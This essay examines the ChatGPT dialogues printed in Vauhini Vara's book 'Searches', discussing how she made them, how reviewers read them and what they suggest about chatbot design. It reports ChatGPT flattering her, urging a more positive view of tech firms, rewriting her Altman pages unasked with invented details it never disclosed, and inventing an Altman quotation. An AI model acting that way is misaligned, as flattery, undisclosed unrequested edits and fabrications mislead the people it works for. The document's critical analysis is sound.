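# Vauhini Vara's ChatGPT dialogues in "Searches" and what they show about AI

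## How Vara made the dialogues

Vauhini Vara's *Searches: Selfhood in the Digital Age*, published by Pantheon on 8 April 2025, is a nonfiction book about what large technology companies give their users and what they take in return. Vara gave its chapters to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for comment and printed the running conversation between the chapters. ChatGPT praised her writing, advised her to be more positive about technology companies, and produced flattering passages about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that she had not asked for. How much readers can conclude from these dialogues depends a good deal on what Vara typed, when she typed it, and why.

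Vara began her career as a technology reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* and later launched and edited the business section of the *New Yorker*'s website, according to Vauhini Vara's website. Her first novel, *The Immortal King Rao*, was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. She had profiled Altman in 2017. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Vauhini Vara on the Uses and Abuses of Technology*, that reporting led her to ask for access to an early OpenAI model, with which she wrote "Ghosts", a 2021 essay about her sister's death. So when she began using ChatGPT, she knew far more than most users do about the product and its maker.

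### From language model to chatbot

That early model, GPT-3, behaved quite differently from ChatGPT, though both are large language models. A large language model is a program that takes in some text and computes which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing. The model predicts each next word, and whenever a prediction is wrong, the training process slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. If someone types in a question, the most likely continuation may be another question, as on an exam paper.

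At a book talk hosted by the Internet Archive, Vara said she used GPT-3 by typing something in a box and pressing a button, and the model then continued in a similar style and on a similar subject. At one point, according to Kirkus Reviews, she fed it the first line of *Moby-Dick* repeatedly to see what came out.

OpenAI trained a model of this kind further to turn it into a chatbot. People wrote example conversations, including the assistant's side, for the model to imitate. Others then ranked several answers to the same request. The company used those rankings to train a second program to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusted the chatbot to produce more of the answers that this program scored highly. Training on human ratings makes a chatbot much more useful, but the chatbot also picks up the raters' preferences, and people may well prefer a warm answer to an equally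 accurate cool one. Vara similarly told Khosla, in *Why Vauhini Vara Used ChatGPT to Write a Book About Big Tech*, that as she understands it, the optimism isn't inherent in language models. She said companies designed it in when they turned the models into products, much as bosses in her old customer-service jobs had told her to keep a positive attitude.

A chatbot also computes each reply from the conversation so far, or as much of it as the model can process, including its own earlier answers and whatever the user has said about herself. So the way Vara introduced herself at the start could influence ChatGPT's replies several chapters later.

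### Three layers

The oldest piece in the book dates from 2019, when Vara discovered that Google had been keeping her searches and turned them into an essay for the *New York Times*. She told Robbins (2025), in *Writing in the Age of AI*, that the experience made her realize people put text into the world all the time, some of it very revealing. More such experiments followed, and they became the even-numbered chapters. Chapter 2 consists of search queries ("what should a person be" is one of them), chapter 4 of her Amazon reviews, and chapter 6 of a list of interests that the social media platform X had attributed to her. In other chapters, she sets her learner's Spanish beside Google's translation of it, or uses an image generator to make pictures of family moments that nobody photographed.

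Vara left out one experiment she had planned, a collage of other people's tweets. In an interview for *Processing*, Counter Craft's newsletter series about how writers work, she explained that using their words without consent would have repeated what she was suggesting technology companies do.

Vara proposed only the experimental chapters to Lisa Lucas, then her editor at Pantheon, and those were all she handed in. Lucas loved them but thought readers might miss the subtext, and she suggested adding an introduction and a conclusion. Vara became convinced that the book needed a whole new arc. She drafted the odd-numbered chapters in about a month, although she says her first two books took more than ten years each. These chapters mix memoir with reporting. *An Excerpt from Searches*, a passage from chapter 1 printed by a bookseller, moves between her sister's cancer and the story of how Google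 learned to make money from what people search for.

The dialogues are the third layer. The table of contents listed by the bookseller K12 Savings has sixteen numbered chapters and eight unnumbered pieces, one before chapter 1 and one after every second chapter through chapter 14. The first two pieces are about two pages each, and the longest, which follows "Ghosts", is about seventeen. Together, the eight pieces fill roughly fifty of the book's 325 or so pages. Vara set ChatGPT's words in a sans-serif typeface and her own in a serif one, partly for clarity and partly, she said at the Internet Archive talk, to poke fun at the look of technology products.

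The conversation stops before the last two chapters. The final chapter is a collage of women's anonymous answers to a survey about being alive. Vara told the writer Sarah Viren, in *Portrait of ChatGPT as a Young Artist*, that she meant to argue through the form itself for human beings having the final word.

### Lucas's other suggestion

Lucas had also commented that the first manuscript barely discussed ChatGPT, though everyone was talking about it by then. She wondered what would happen if Vara fed the chatbot some chapters.

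Vara has described her initial reaction several times, always negatively. She described it to Khosla as "horror and disgust", and in an interview of late March 2025, Write or Die Magazine's *Vauhini Vara*, she remembered thinking "what a dumb conceit". She has given two reasons for changing her mind. One was her rule for choosing material for the even-numbered chapters, which had to reveal something about her and about the product, and by extension about the company behind it. She wondered whether a conversation with ChatGPT could meet that rule. She told Viren that when she tried it, it did, in ways that went beyond what she expected.

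Her other reason was what she calls complicity: users help give technology companies their power by using their products. She told Khosla that she pushes at the limits of her own complicity throughout the book, and that letting ChatGPT engage with her work would be almost the most extreme form of it.

These reasons aren't quite the same, because handing a book to ChatGPT is an act of complicity whatever comes back, while the test could fail. The test seems to have decided whether the dialogues went into the book, since Vara told Hassanwalia, in *A History Of The Internet, Told Through Human Emotion*, that she would have left the exchange out if nothing interesting had happened. That is a sensible rule for a writer, but if ChatGPT had returned dull and even-handed notes, the book would probably contain no dialogues, and readers would never have learned of the attempt.

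### What she did

Vara finished writing before she gave ChatGPT most of the book, two chapters at a time, and acted as if she wanted advice on how to write it. Published accounts are sometimes unclear about this order. The introduction to a questionnaire she answered for Longreads describes her consulting ChatGPT while she was working on the book. Vara corrected the order in *Vauhini Vara*, an interview for the writers' organisation PEN America, after Hiremath suggested that she had chatted with it as she wrote.

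Following the book's design, each pair consisted of an odd-numbered narrative chapter and the experimental chapter after it. Vara and ChatGPT discussed each pair before she offered the next one. She thinks of the result as one long conversation.

Vara took none of ChatGPT's advice. In July 2025 she told Terry Gross, on the American public radio programme Fresh Air, that she had taken care to keep the chatbot's rhetoric out of her own prose and that she objected on philosophical grounds to using anything it suggested. The episode is archived under the title of its other item, *Why ending 'The Late Show' is a Paramount error* (2025). Her human editors later asked for changes, so the printed chapters may differ in places from the text that ChatGPT received.

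Vara told Hassanwalia that she went through the exercise "a number of different times" to see whether it would turn out similarly, and that, relatively speaking, it did. This is some evidence that the printed conversation wasn't a fluke, since a chatbot can give quite different answers to the same message. But she didn't say how many times she tried it or what she counted as similar, and the book's readers have only the version she printed.

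The part Vara played is clear from the opening lines, which Wiener quotes in a *New Yorker* review of the book. Vara asks whether she can paste in some writing and talk about it. ChatGPT agrees and asks which themes it should concentrate on. She answers, "Nothing in particular," says she would just love to hear its reaction, and adds, "I'm nervous."

That opening does not steer the chatbot toward any subject, so its later attention to the reputation of technology companies is more telling. But Vara also says she is nervous. A person who says that is asking for reassurance, and a program that people have rated for helpfulness will very likely give it, so the kindness of the early replies is weak evidence of anything. Her later questions were less open. Luca Messarra, the literary scholar who moderated the Internet Archive talk, observed that she often asks ChatGPT how it feels about her portrayal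 of the industry.

### A performance and a contest

Vara told Hiremath that the dialogues were a performance in which she played a character, an author seeking help with a book in progress. She said she was interested in how products like ChatGPT can manipulate people and how people can manipulate them. In Write or Die Magazine, she called the exchange a kind of "power game", with manipulation on both sides.

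Vara concealed her purpose from ChatGPT and posed as someone she wasn't. It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT manipulated her. A chatbot's wording can steer a user, but calling that manipulation suggests that someone intended it, and Vara told Gross that she has no way of knowing why ChatGPT responded as it did.

Vara told Viren that, besides considering what the conversation revealed, she asked herself whether it could carry a story that moved forward, and she came to read it as an intellectual power struggle. She told Hassanwalia she hoped readers would notice the chatbot's loaded language, wonder whether the author would notice it too, and then have the satisfaction of seeing her respond. This matters to anyone using the dialogues as evidence, because when the Vara on the page lets a slanted phrase pass, she may have missed it or may be waiting for a better moment.

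Gross asked her on Fresh Air whether it is ethical to mislead a chatbot. "A hundred percent," Vara said, claiming, amid laughter, the full authority of a journalist. She reasoned that people relate to these products very differently from how they relate to one another. She feels strongly about accuracy and ethics when she talks to people, as a reporter or otherwise, but she finds it interesting, even freeing, to play with the usual rules of communication when she talks to a product.

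That seems right about ChatGPT, if it isn't something that can be wronged. But readers could get a false idea of how the book was written, as some interviewers evidently did. Vara addresses this by disclosing her use of AI. At the Internet Archive talk, she said that she feels strongly about disclosure and that a section at the back of the book explains how the pieces were made and how much AI-generated language they contain.

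At the same talk, Vara compared her approach to academic research that uncovers a product's biases by using the product. She said she had approached ChatGPT with curiosity and wasn't trying to catch it out. The two methods are similar, although a researcher would normally fix the questions in advance and report every run.

### The date and the model

In the interviews, Vara doesn't date the conversations. But she told Counter Craft shortly before publication in April 2025 that she had sent Lucas the first manuscript "around this time last year", or roughly March or April 2024. Lucas then had to read it, and Vara needed another month to draft the odd-numbered chapters. Every pair included one of these chapters, so the dialogues are very unlikely to have begun before about May 2024.

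The latest date Vara could have made the dialogues is less certain than the earliest. In *Dear Librarians*, a letter dated 28 January, Vara (2025) asks what people can learn about themselves from their ChatGPT conversations, Google searches and Amazon reviews, so the dialogues were presumably in the book by then. A publisher also needs months to edit and print a book. The best guess is that she made them in the second half of 2024.

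The model she used is even less certain. In her interviews with Viren, Khosla, Hiremath and Gross, Vara refers only to "ChatGPT", without a version. The K12 Savings listing shows a section called "Notes on Process" on page 331, which would be the natural place for a version number if she recorded one.

The gap matters because OpenAI ran several models under the ChatGPT name in those months. It introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, in July. Vara told Gross in 2025 that she tends to use ChatGPT without logging in, which would have given her whatever model OpenAI then assigned to logged-out users, but she didn't say whether she had done so for the book. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so anyone who pastes the same chapters into ChatGPT today will be testing a different model.

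## What ChatGPT told her

When Vara told ChatGPT "I'm nervous," it cheerfully replied that this was completely understandable, with an exclamation mark, and that sharing one's writing can feel very personal, according to *This author used ChatGPT as a mirror for her life*, a page from the Seattle public radio station KUOW. It added, "I'm here to provide a supportive and constructive perspective," and told her to take her time.

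At that point Vara hadn't pasted in any of the book, so ChatGPT had promised support for chapters it didn't have. The promise stayed in the conversation and, like her nervousness, may have made later replies more supportive. Vara evidently thought the phrase worth keeping, since the first dialogue is titled "A Supportive and Constructive Perspective" in the table of contents listed by K12 Savings.

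### Praise before criticism

The second dialogue also takes its title from ChatGPT, which wrote, "Thank you for sharing." In *Search History*, her review of the book for the *Nation*, Lalami (2025) likens ChatGPT to a polite student in a writing workshop. It went on to call the narrative a "poignant reflection" on how the internet had changed people and societies. It also wrote that the theme of Vara's attempts to avoid Amazon, and the inner conflict they caused her, "is well explored". Lalami found that the replies grew more specific as the book went on, and thought their chapter summaries fairly accurate, if superficial.

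"Well explored" could describe almost any competent essay, and it wouldn't help a writer decide what to cut. Gross observed on Fresh Air that ChatGPT always praised Vara's work before criticizing it, telling her how well written it was or how it brought together the history of technology and her own history.

The experimental chapters were a harder test for ChatGPT, because a list of search queries has no argument to summarise. Shelby Hinte, who interviewed Vara for Write or Die Magazine, remembered laughing halfway through one of the lists when she realised that ChatGPT would have to respond to it. She wondered if it would be baffled, but its response was at least semi-articulate. Vara said ChatGPT sometimes "sort of understood" what an experiment was about and sometimes didn't.

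ChatGPT was also warm in the small talk between chapters. When Vara asked whether she could share a couple more, it answered that it was "looking forward to reading them", a line Gross read on air. A person who writes that has been anticipating the chapters, if only briefly, but a chatbot computes only when a message arrives and does not look forward to anything between messages. The reply is an ordinary courtesy, but it suggests a reader who has enjoyed the book so far and wants more.

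### Confident and wrong

In one exchange, Vara asks ChatGPT who she is. Hinte thought this was one of the funniest things in the book because ChatGPT gets Vara wrong in such an authoritative tone.

Vara had been asking this question for some time. In *One Year In and ChatGPT Already Has Us Doing Its Bidding*, a late 2023 opinion piece for the *New York Times*, she recalled that it was one of the first things she tried. ChatGPT correctly answered that she was a journalist. It also said that she was born in California and had won a Gerald Loeb Award and a National Magazine Award, but she was born in Saskatchewan and had won neither award. On another occasion, it credited her with *Kinsmen and Strangers*, a nonfiction book she never wrote about peacemaking in northern Australia. Vara played along and replied that she had found the reporting "fraught and difficult".

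"Thank you for your important work," ChatGPT answered.

Those exchanges took place in 2023, well before she could have made the printed dialogues, and possibly with an older model. But chapter 13 of *Searches* is titled "Thank You for Your Important Work", so the book probably includes the story of the imaginary Australian book. That story is also the best guide to how seriously to take ChatGPT's compliments, because the program thanked her for work that nobody had done, in much the same tone it later used to thank her for chapters she had written.

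Vara can easily catch a false birthplace. Hinte also noticed that some of the information ChatGPT supplied later in the book left out women or people of colour, which is harder to spot because nothing on the page is untrue.

### ChatGPT on its own manner

Vara asked ChatGPT about its own style, including what it means when a chatbot calls itself "I". According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, she also asked why it used the first-person plural. It answered that doing so encourages users to "let down their guard" and fosters "a sense of identification and loyalty" with its parent company. This exchange probably appears in the fifth dialogue, given its title, "Lowering Defenses".

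When Vara asked why it seemed programmed to flatter and to sound kind, ChatGPT replied that its way of communicating was "designed to foster trust and confidence in my responses", which it said could be both helpful and misleading. Gross thought this very true and wondered whether the chatbot was actually being transparent. Vara supposed it was being as transparent as it could be, but she had little confidence that it always would be, because it is a machine generating words and can't reliably make them accurate. Hinte recalled that in another conversation ChatGPT described its authoritative tone as "implied objectivity".

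ChatGPT has no record of its developers' reasons to consult, so these answers are not inside information, even though they read like confessions. It generates a likely reply, and Vara's question had already supplied much of the content. Someone who asks a chatbot why it seems programmed to flatter reveals what sort of answer she expects, and a program that tends to agree with its users will tend to give that answer. So the admission about trust may be a product of the same agreeableness it describes.

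ChatGPT's statement may still be true. Vara told Gross that OpenAI has said it designs ChatGPT to foster trust and appear helpful. OpenAI's statement is much better evidence than the chatbot's because the company is in a position to know.

### "More negative than positive"

As Vara gave ChatGPT her chapters on particular companies, the conversation turned to whether she was being fair to them. Her account differs slightly in emphasis from the printed exchange that Lalami quotes. As she told it on Fresh Air, she asked an open question about what feedback ChatGPT had, and it volunteered that she could be more positive.

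In the exchange Lalami quotes, Vara herself tells ChatGPT that she guesses it "would still point out" that her portrayal of big technology companies is more negative than positive overall. ChatGPT readily agrees and lists the exploitative practices she has covered. When she asks how she might balance the portrait, it produces a bulleted list of the good things technology has done for humanity. Lalami offers this as an example of how easily a user can prime the chatbot.

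Both accounts can be right. The word "still" suggests that the subject had come up before, and so do two of the titles. "The Balance of These Narratives" follows the Amazon chapters, and "Acknowledge Positive Contributions" comes two chapters later. If ChatGPT supplied those phrases, as it supplied the first two titles, balance came up in at least two dialogues. But Vara requested the list of technology's benefits, so it wasn't spontaneous advocacy.

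The advice wasn't unreasonable. A human editor might well tell a writer that her picture of an industry is one-sided, and Vara told Write or Die Magazine that she constantly asked herself whether she was being fair. When Gross asked her whether the suggestion had exposed the chatbot's bias, her own, or both, Vara didn't choose.

ChatGPT's attempt at balance is easier to fault. Vara's chapters concern particular companies, and her pages on Amazon, for example, cover warehouse injuries, lobbying and workers who need food assistance. A list of what technology has contributed to humanity doesn't address such criticism, because someone can be grateful for the internet and still think that Amazon's warehouses hurt too many people. Vara made a related complaint to Khosla, that ChatGPT's optimism amounts to admitting there are problems and then telling everyone to look on the bright side.

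### The Altman passages

Vara gave ChatGPT the pages of her book about Sam Altman, and it produced new versions of them. "I never asked AI to write a revision," she said in Write or Die Magazine, nor had she asked it for any text about him.

Vara said on Fresh Air that ChatGPT's sample paragraphs for the book presented Altman as a visionary leader who is also a pragmatist. The description is flattering because it counters the usual complaints that visionaries are impractical and that pragmatists have no larger purpose.

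Vara objected that the new text was much more credulously positive than anything she would write. She also pointed out that ChatGPT had put fictional details into a work of nonfiction, and that it hadn't disclosed any of these changes. Hinte, who called her response to the passages visceral, was struck by how many of the added details seemed unrelated to the original.

The invented details seem worse than the praise. A writer who dislikes a paragraph's tone can delete the adjectives, but a made-up detail looks just like a reported one. Vara had profiled Altman and had just written the pages herself, so she was about as well placed as anyone to spot the additions. Even so, she said it took a fair amount of critical thought to see what was happening, and she doubted that everyone who uses ChatGPT would apply that skill. Someone who asked it to polish a profile of a person they barely knew could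 end up publishing invented details about them.

Vara says she didn't ask ChatGPT to rewrite anything, and there is no reason to doubt her. But she had posed as an author who wanted help with her book, and chatbots often illustrate advice with a sample paragraph. She had also supplied Altman as a subject, and ChatGPT had advised her to be more positive before it wrote the passages, so an unrequested draft with a more positive tone isn't very surprising. Her prompts do less to explain why the draft included made-up facts or why it praised Altman in particular so highly.

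The chapters about Google's founders and Amazon's Jeff Bezos offer a rough comparison. Vara had already given them to ChatGPT, and when she describes the Altman passages to Gross or to Hinte, she doesn't mention ChatGPT rewriting those earlier chapters unasked. This is suggestive because neither company makes ChatGPT. But it is far from a controlled test, because she shared those chapters near the start, before so much of the conversation had been about balance.

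### An epilogue on request

Vara asked ChatGPT to write an epilogue. Robbins places the epilogue just before the last two chapters, where K12 Savings lists a three-page dialogue called "Hey, Sis".

In the epilogue, Altman supposedly says that "AI can give us the tools to explore our humanity" in ways people never imagined, and that using those tools wisely is up to us. Robbins called the quotation "very fake", but she also found the epilogue lovely, especially the quotation, and asked Vara whether any of ChatGPT's writing had moved her. Vara said her own interpretation was different but declined to call Robbins's wrong.

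Vara asked for the epilogue, and ChatGPT made up the quotation. For a journalist, an invented quotation is about the most damaging thing an assistant could add to a draft. It would be especially hard to detect in this book, because Vara has interviewed Altman and readers would assume he had made the remark to her.

The hopeful tone is less remarkable, because these programs had been giving Vara hopeful endings for years. In 2021, she gave GPT-3 one sentence about her sister's cancer diagnosis, and it wrote a story that ended with the sister "doing great now", although Vara's sister had died. *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers*, an excerpt from the book, describes a similar result from Sudowrite, a fiction-writing tool that uses several models, including the one behind ChatGPT. Vara gave it the premise of her own darkly comic story about an alcoholic woman who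 has vomited somewhere in her house and can't remember where. Sudowrite turned it into a tale of redemption in which the woman resolves to clean up her act.

ChatGPT had also produced something similar to the epilogue before. For her 2023 opinion piece, Vara asked it what the journalist Vauhini Vara thinks of AI, and it replied that it didn't have enough information. She then asked for a fictional story about a journalist of that name writing about AI for the *New York Times*. In the story, the fictional Vara's words convey that bringing AI into people's lives could be "a beautiful and collaborative composition if conducted with care". In the real article, Vara warned about the power of AI companies.

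An upbeat ending is weak evidence that ChatGPT favours OpenAI, because ChatGPT also gives upbeat endings to stories about alcoholics and cancer patients. The fake quotation is somewhat stronger evidence, because it gives Altman, the company's chief executive, a wise line in a book that criticises his industry. But he had already come up in the conversation, which may be enough to explain why ChatGPT brought him up again.

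### Three interviewers try it

Several people who interviewed Vara about *Searches* consulted ChatGPT themselves. Robbins asked it what her first question should be. It gave a one-sentence description of the book, then suggested asking what moment or experience had made Vara realise she needed to write it. Vara had wondered "what kind of crap" it would come up with, but she decided the question wasn't bad. Robbins thought the summary was unnecessary, and Vara agreed, saying, "I know what my book is about." Robbins then asked her the question, and Vara gave a useful answer about the 2019 Google-search essay.

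Viren asked ChatGPT for a parting question, so that Vara could have the last word by answering it. ChatGPT suggested asking about her "hopes or concerns" for storytelling in a world shaped by AI, and whether she saw a path forward on which such tools "enhance or transform" human connection. Vara pointed out that the question mentions hopes before concerns and offers her a choice between a positive effect and a neutral one. She added that "yes" is the easier answer to a question in that form, then declined to answer it.

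Her point about word order is a little weak, since "hopes or concerns" is how people tend to say it. The other pair of verbs supports her better. The question left out the possibility that AI damages human connection, which a neutral question would have allowed for. But Viren had told ChatGPT she wanted a question for an author, and closing questions in literary interviews usually invite some hope.

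Terry Gross asked ChatGPT what questions Terry Gross would ask Vauhini Vara on Fresh Air. It listed some questions and praised Gross as a sensitive interviewer who asks deep ones. Gross told Vara that the questions touched on subjects she wanted to explore, but that they were broad and had no point of view. None followed up on another, whereas Gross prepares hers so that one leads into the next.

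Each of these trials was a single attempt, and none of the three interviewers was trying to run an experiment. But the trials do show ChatGPT producing its summaries and compliments for people who hadn't begun by saying they were nervous. Gross's result also bears on the Altman passages, though neither she nor Vara remarked on this. She had asked about Terry Gross by name, so ChatGPT may have been describing a famous broadcaster without any sign that she was typing. If it writes this warmly about well-known people in general, Altman's position at OpenAI explains less about its portrait of him than it first appears. Testing this would require giving ChatGPT equally critical pages about the heads of rival companies and comparing the responses.

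## How Vara explains it, and how readers took it

Vara's explanation of ChatGPT's manner starts with OpenAI's investors, who want the company to be very profitable. To achieve that, it needs a great many people to use its product, and people use a product more when they feel comfortable with it and trust it. When Gross asked her on Fresh Air what "I" refers to when a chatbot uses it, Vara answered that the "I" is a fictional creation of the company. A program that calls itself "I" feels a bit like another person, and Vara thinks a company might choose that wording to build trust.

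The comparison with customer service that she made to Khosla partly fits this argument, because a friendly voice on a helpline benefits the employer whatever the person answering feels. It explains less well where a chatbot's friendliness comes from, because training on human ratings can make a chatbot warm without any instruction to be positive. Vara's argument still holds, since a company that wants to keep its users has little reason to remove a tone they enjoy, but no one can tell from the tone alone that OpenAI planned it.

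Vara finds the same motive in the industry's vocabulary. In Open Magazine's *A Journalist Reveals the Power and Danger of Technology*, she questions the word "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements. She thinks it caught on because technology firms like their products to seem human, and the word suggests a person not in his right mind rather than a malfunctioning product.

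On Fresh Air, Vara extended the argument with what she called speculation. Few users pay for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief financial officer had told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company was looking into advertising. People who trust a chatbot tell it about their marriages and their bosses. From these conversations, a company could learn which wording persuades each user and use it to recommend products. If so, a friendly manner would be valuable to the company partly because it encourages people to talk.

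Khosla pointed out that Vara calls herself an optimist in the book, and asked how it felt to see the same trait in ChatGPT. Vara found it grating. She said that as an optimist she recognises real problems and hopes for a different future, while ChatGPT treats the way things are now as perfectly fine. The difference matters for a book like hers because only her kind of optimism gives a writer a reason to criticise technology companies.

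### The harder case of Sam Altman

The commercial argument is most convincing when applied to flattery of the user. A writer who is complimented may come back for more, but she gains nothing from praise for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and she may trust the product less if she notices the slant. The Altman passages therefore need further explanation, and Vara is much more cautious about them.

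Vara told Gross that OpenAI may have deliberately built ChatGPT to spout propaganda about its chief executive, an explanation she said would be fun to give and would support a strong critique. She thinks it is also possible that the text the model learned from happens to favour people like Altman. She said there could be all kinds of other reasons, and "we just don't know."

Her two explanations lead to different predictions. Rival companies train their chatbots on much of the same public writing, so if that writing is the cause, their chatbots should praise Altman about as warmly as ChatGPT does. If OpenAI deliberately favoured him, rival chatbots should praise him less warmly. Vara's dialogues are all with ChatGPT, so they can't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

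Vara thinks that not knowing why ChatGPT says what it does is itself a problem. She told Counter Craft that these models are black boxes and that even she finds it hard to analyse their output for bias. A newspaper reader who knows that the owner has a stake in a story can take that into account, but a ChatGPT user can't tell whether an answer reflects company policy, slanted training text or neither. This seems the strongest part of her case, since it holds whichever explanation is right. It is less clear how much a company could do about the problem. OpenAI could publish its instructions to the chatbot and what it tells its raters to reward, but even OpenAI may be unable to trace a particular sentence about Altman to its cause.

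When Gross asked Vara whether the advice to be more positive exposed the chatbot's bias or Vara's own, Vara said the question got to the heart of what is problematic about these technologies, then talked about why ChatGPT might have given it. She didn't say whether her book was too negative.

She came closer to an answer in Write or Die Magazine, where she said that the book clearly has a point of view. When an opinion appealed to her but didn't seem to rest on fact, she attributed it to a scholar who holds it. She also concedes some points to the companies. According to a review in City AM, she writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gets too little credit for his point that people control many aspects of how the company uses their information.

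The book may be unfair, but ChatGPT's advice doesn't prove it, because ChatGPT might give the same advice to anyone who criticises an industry. One could test this by giving it a book that praises technology companies and seeing whether it suggests adding more criticism.

### Complicity

Vara holds the companies only partly responsible. She told Counter Craft that people usually describe big technology in one of two ways. Critics present users as victims with no say, and the companies reply that users could leave but stay because they benefit from the product. Vara thinks both descriptions are accurate, and that the benefit and the harm are connected. "They hurt us because they help us," she told Hassanwalia.

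Vara gave the example of Google, which promises information and whose business depends on extracting information from its users. She said that Meta promises to connect people and profits from learning how they are connected, and that OpenAI promises language and takes language from its users to improve its models. It is hard to use these companies' products without giving them this data.

Vara said some readers thought she was arguing that technology companies are bad in some ways and good in others. That reading misses the connection between the benefits and the harms. In her account, more benefits would also mean more people using the products and more power for the companies. If the benefits and harms were separate, a critic could reasonably set one against the other, as ChatGPT did when it listed what technology has done for humanity.

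She then accepts the companies' defence that people choose to use their products, and concludes that people can also make other choices, individually or together. She told Gross that predictions of AI taking everything over suggest people have no say, and pointed out that most Americans had still not tried ChatGPT by July 2025.

Her own history with Google complicates the word "choose." She told Khosla that she had never turned off Google's record of her searches, which goes back to 2005, because she found it interesting to have. But she told Gross that when she discovered the record in 2019, she "could have sworn" she had turned it off. Both statements can be true if she has knowingly left it on since then. Before that, though, she was apparently giving Google her searches while believing that she wasn't, which is hard to call a choice.

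The Amazon chapter collects reviews in which Vara explains why she bought things from a company she otherwise boycotts. Publishers Weekly took it to illustrate how hard it is to live without a monopolistic company. Vara told Hassanwalia that these companies would cease to exist if everyone stopped using their products tomorrow, but one person quitting changes almost nothing.

Vara avoids recommending a remedy. When Hassanwalia suggested that resistance could be a boycott, Vara added that it could be an art project. She said that proposing one correct response would replicate the companies' own rhetoric. She gave Khosla a more concrete example, Wikipedia, which anyone can read or edit and which doesn't exploit its users' personal information, though she noted that its contributors are disproportionately white, male and English-speaking. Wikipedia shows that a popular technology can work this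 way, but not how people could get a company like OpenAI to do the same.

The dialogues are an experiment in making a different choice while still using the product. Vara told Hiremath that she wanted to find out whether people could use these tools for their own purposes, and whether doing so could free them of complicity. Her other remarks to Hiremath suggest that it can't, at least for now. She said that nobody owns language, so anyone can use it against the powerful, but that AI is expensive to build and run, and using it enriches the investors who pay for it. An unfriendly conversation with ChatGPT presumably enriches them just as a friendly one does.

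### What a chatbot lacks as a reader

Vara also makes an argument about communication that would apply even if no company profited from ChatGPT. She draws on a 2021 paper she quotes in the book, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. Their term "stochastic parrot" refers to a program that strings words together according to how probable the combinations are, without reference to meaning.

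Vara told Counter Craft that when she speaks, she has her own perspective and a mental picture of the person she is addressing. When she writes a book, that person is an imagined reader. A language model, she says, has no individual perspective and doesn't conceive of an addressee as people do. Its replies look like communication, so users assume, wrongly in her view, that it understands communication as they do.

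Vara told Khosla that ChatGPT would make a poor literary critic because she values a precise and original point of view, while ChatGPT tends toward whatever is statistically probable. This is also a serious objection to using ChatGPT as an editor. A good editor who asks for more balance has some idea of what the writer is trying to do and has in mind a reader who might object.

Her point about the addressee needs some qualification. ChatGPT responded to her nervousness with reassurance, so its replies depend on what a user reveals. When Vara worries about advertising, she also assumes that a chatbot could tailor its language to each person's vulnerabilities. The two views are consistent if she means that the model adapts to people without understanding them, but then its lack of understanding doesn't make it any less persuasive.

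A model without a perspective may still produce text that isn't neutral. Vara told Write or Die Magazine that people should ask about the "institutional perspective" of the companies behind these products. She went further with Hassanwalia, comparing ChatGPT to the characters in a memoir by Arundhati Roy. Roy communicates with her readers through characters she has constructed, and Vara concluded that someone who talks to ChatGPT is really talking to OpenAI. The comparison overstates the company's control. Roy chose her sentences, whereas OpenAI influenced the kind of sentences ChatGPT tends to produce, and probably no one there chose the ones Vara received about Altman.

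### Ending with other people

Vara ends the book with women's anonymous survey answers rather than ChatGPT's words or her own. She told Viren that readers could reasonably take this as an argument for the human over the machine, but she was more interested in how people's agency fares against those who use technological and other systems to stifle it.

Her explanation to Counter Craft was more about language. She said that companies build a model to sound like an average human, so it doesn't sound like any real one, and that neither she nor a model could have invented the answers she received. She told Khosla that authorship is always communal, and that she has published oral histories under her own name made up entirely of other people's words. She cares whether the words come from people or from machines that corporations own.

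G. S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell who reviewed the book for Alta, thought the chapter made Vara's argument less clear. Readers can't easily tell one speaker from another, and he compared the effect to an unmediated social media feed. Open Magazine's reviewer was more sympathetic and suggested reading the voices as a sort of Greek chorus.

Hans has a point about the form. A mass of writing by unnamed people looks rather like the material companies train language models on. Vara's contributors answered her questions willingly, which is an important difference, but readers can't see that in the prose and have to be told.

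### How readers took the dialogues

Vara told Hiremath that some early interpretations of the book were "wildly different" from her own. She was glad of the variety because she believes that an author and a reader create a text together, but part of her wanted to object that this wasn't what she meant. According to the Novel Dialogue podcast episode *Who Owns These Tools?* (2025), Vara has written that several reviewers seemed to mistake her engagement with ChatGPT for an uncritical embrace of large language models.

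Many reviewers saw that she was critical. Hans praised her sharp eye for the claims of technology evangelists. Michele Elam, a professor of English at Stanford, described the book in Stanford Magazine's *Tell Me More* (2025) as part chatbot experiment, part critique of the industry and part confession of giving in to its lures. City AM called Vara neither an evangelist nor a pure adversary. One reader on NetGalley, which offers advance copies to reviewers, liked how she challenged ChatGPT over its tone, portrayal of Altman and ways of ingratiating itself.

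The friendlier reading is easier to find in the short texts that introduce the book. In a line run with Wiener's review, the *New Yorker* said that Vara "consulted ChatGPT to help craft her new book", but that the most moving sections were the ones she wrote herself. KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, announced an interview under a headline that described her as examining selfhood "with Assistance from ChatGPT".

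These descriptions have some basis, since Vara did use an OpenAI model to write "Ghosts". But they are misleading about the dialogues, which she made after finishing her chapters and without taking any of ChatGPT's advice. In its comparison, the *New Yorker* also judges the dialogues by whether they move people, which wasn't why Vara printed ChatGPT's feedback.

Robbins found the chatbot's epilogue lovely, including its invented Altman quotation. But in her introduction to the interview, she wrote that the book seems at first to be a collaboration with language models and "soon reveals itself as an interrogation". Vara had reacted similarly to a line GPT-3 wrote for "Ghosts", about her sister holding her hand at a stoplight. She told Robbins that the line moved her as a reader but didn't satisfy her as a writer, because it wasn't true.

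Hans, by contrast, found the dialogues "forced rather than provocative" and thought that long stretches of unremarkable chatbot prose buried Vara's insights. This is a real drawback of her method, because showing that ChatGPT is repetitive and eager to please requires printing a lot of such prose, and some people will be bored before they reach her replies.

A shorter, annotated transcript would have avoided some of this, but it would also have told readers what to notice. Vara wanted them to catch the slant themselves, as ChatGPT users have to. Readers who miss it are left with the chatbot's flattering picture of Altman. Before publication, Vara expressed a similar worry to Write or Die Magazine, saying she hadn't been sure her argument would be "legible to readers".

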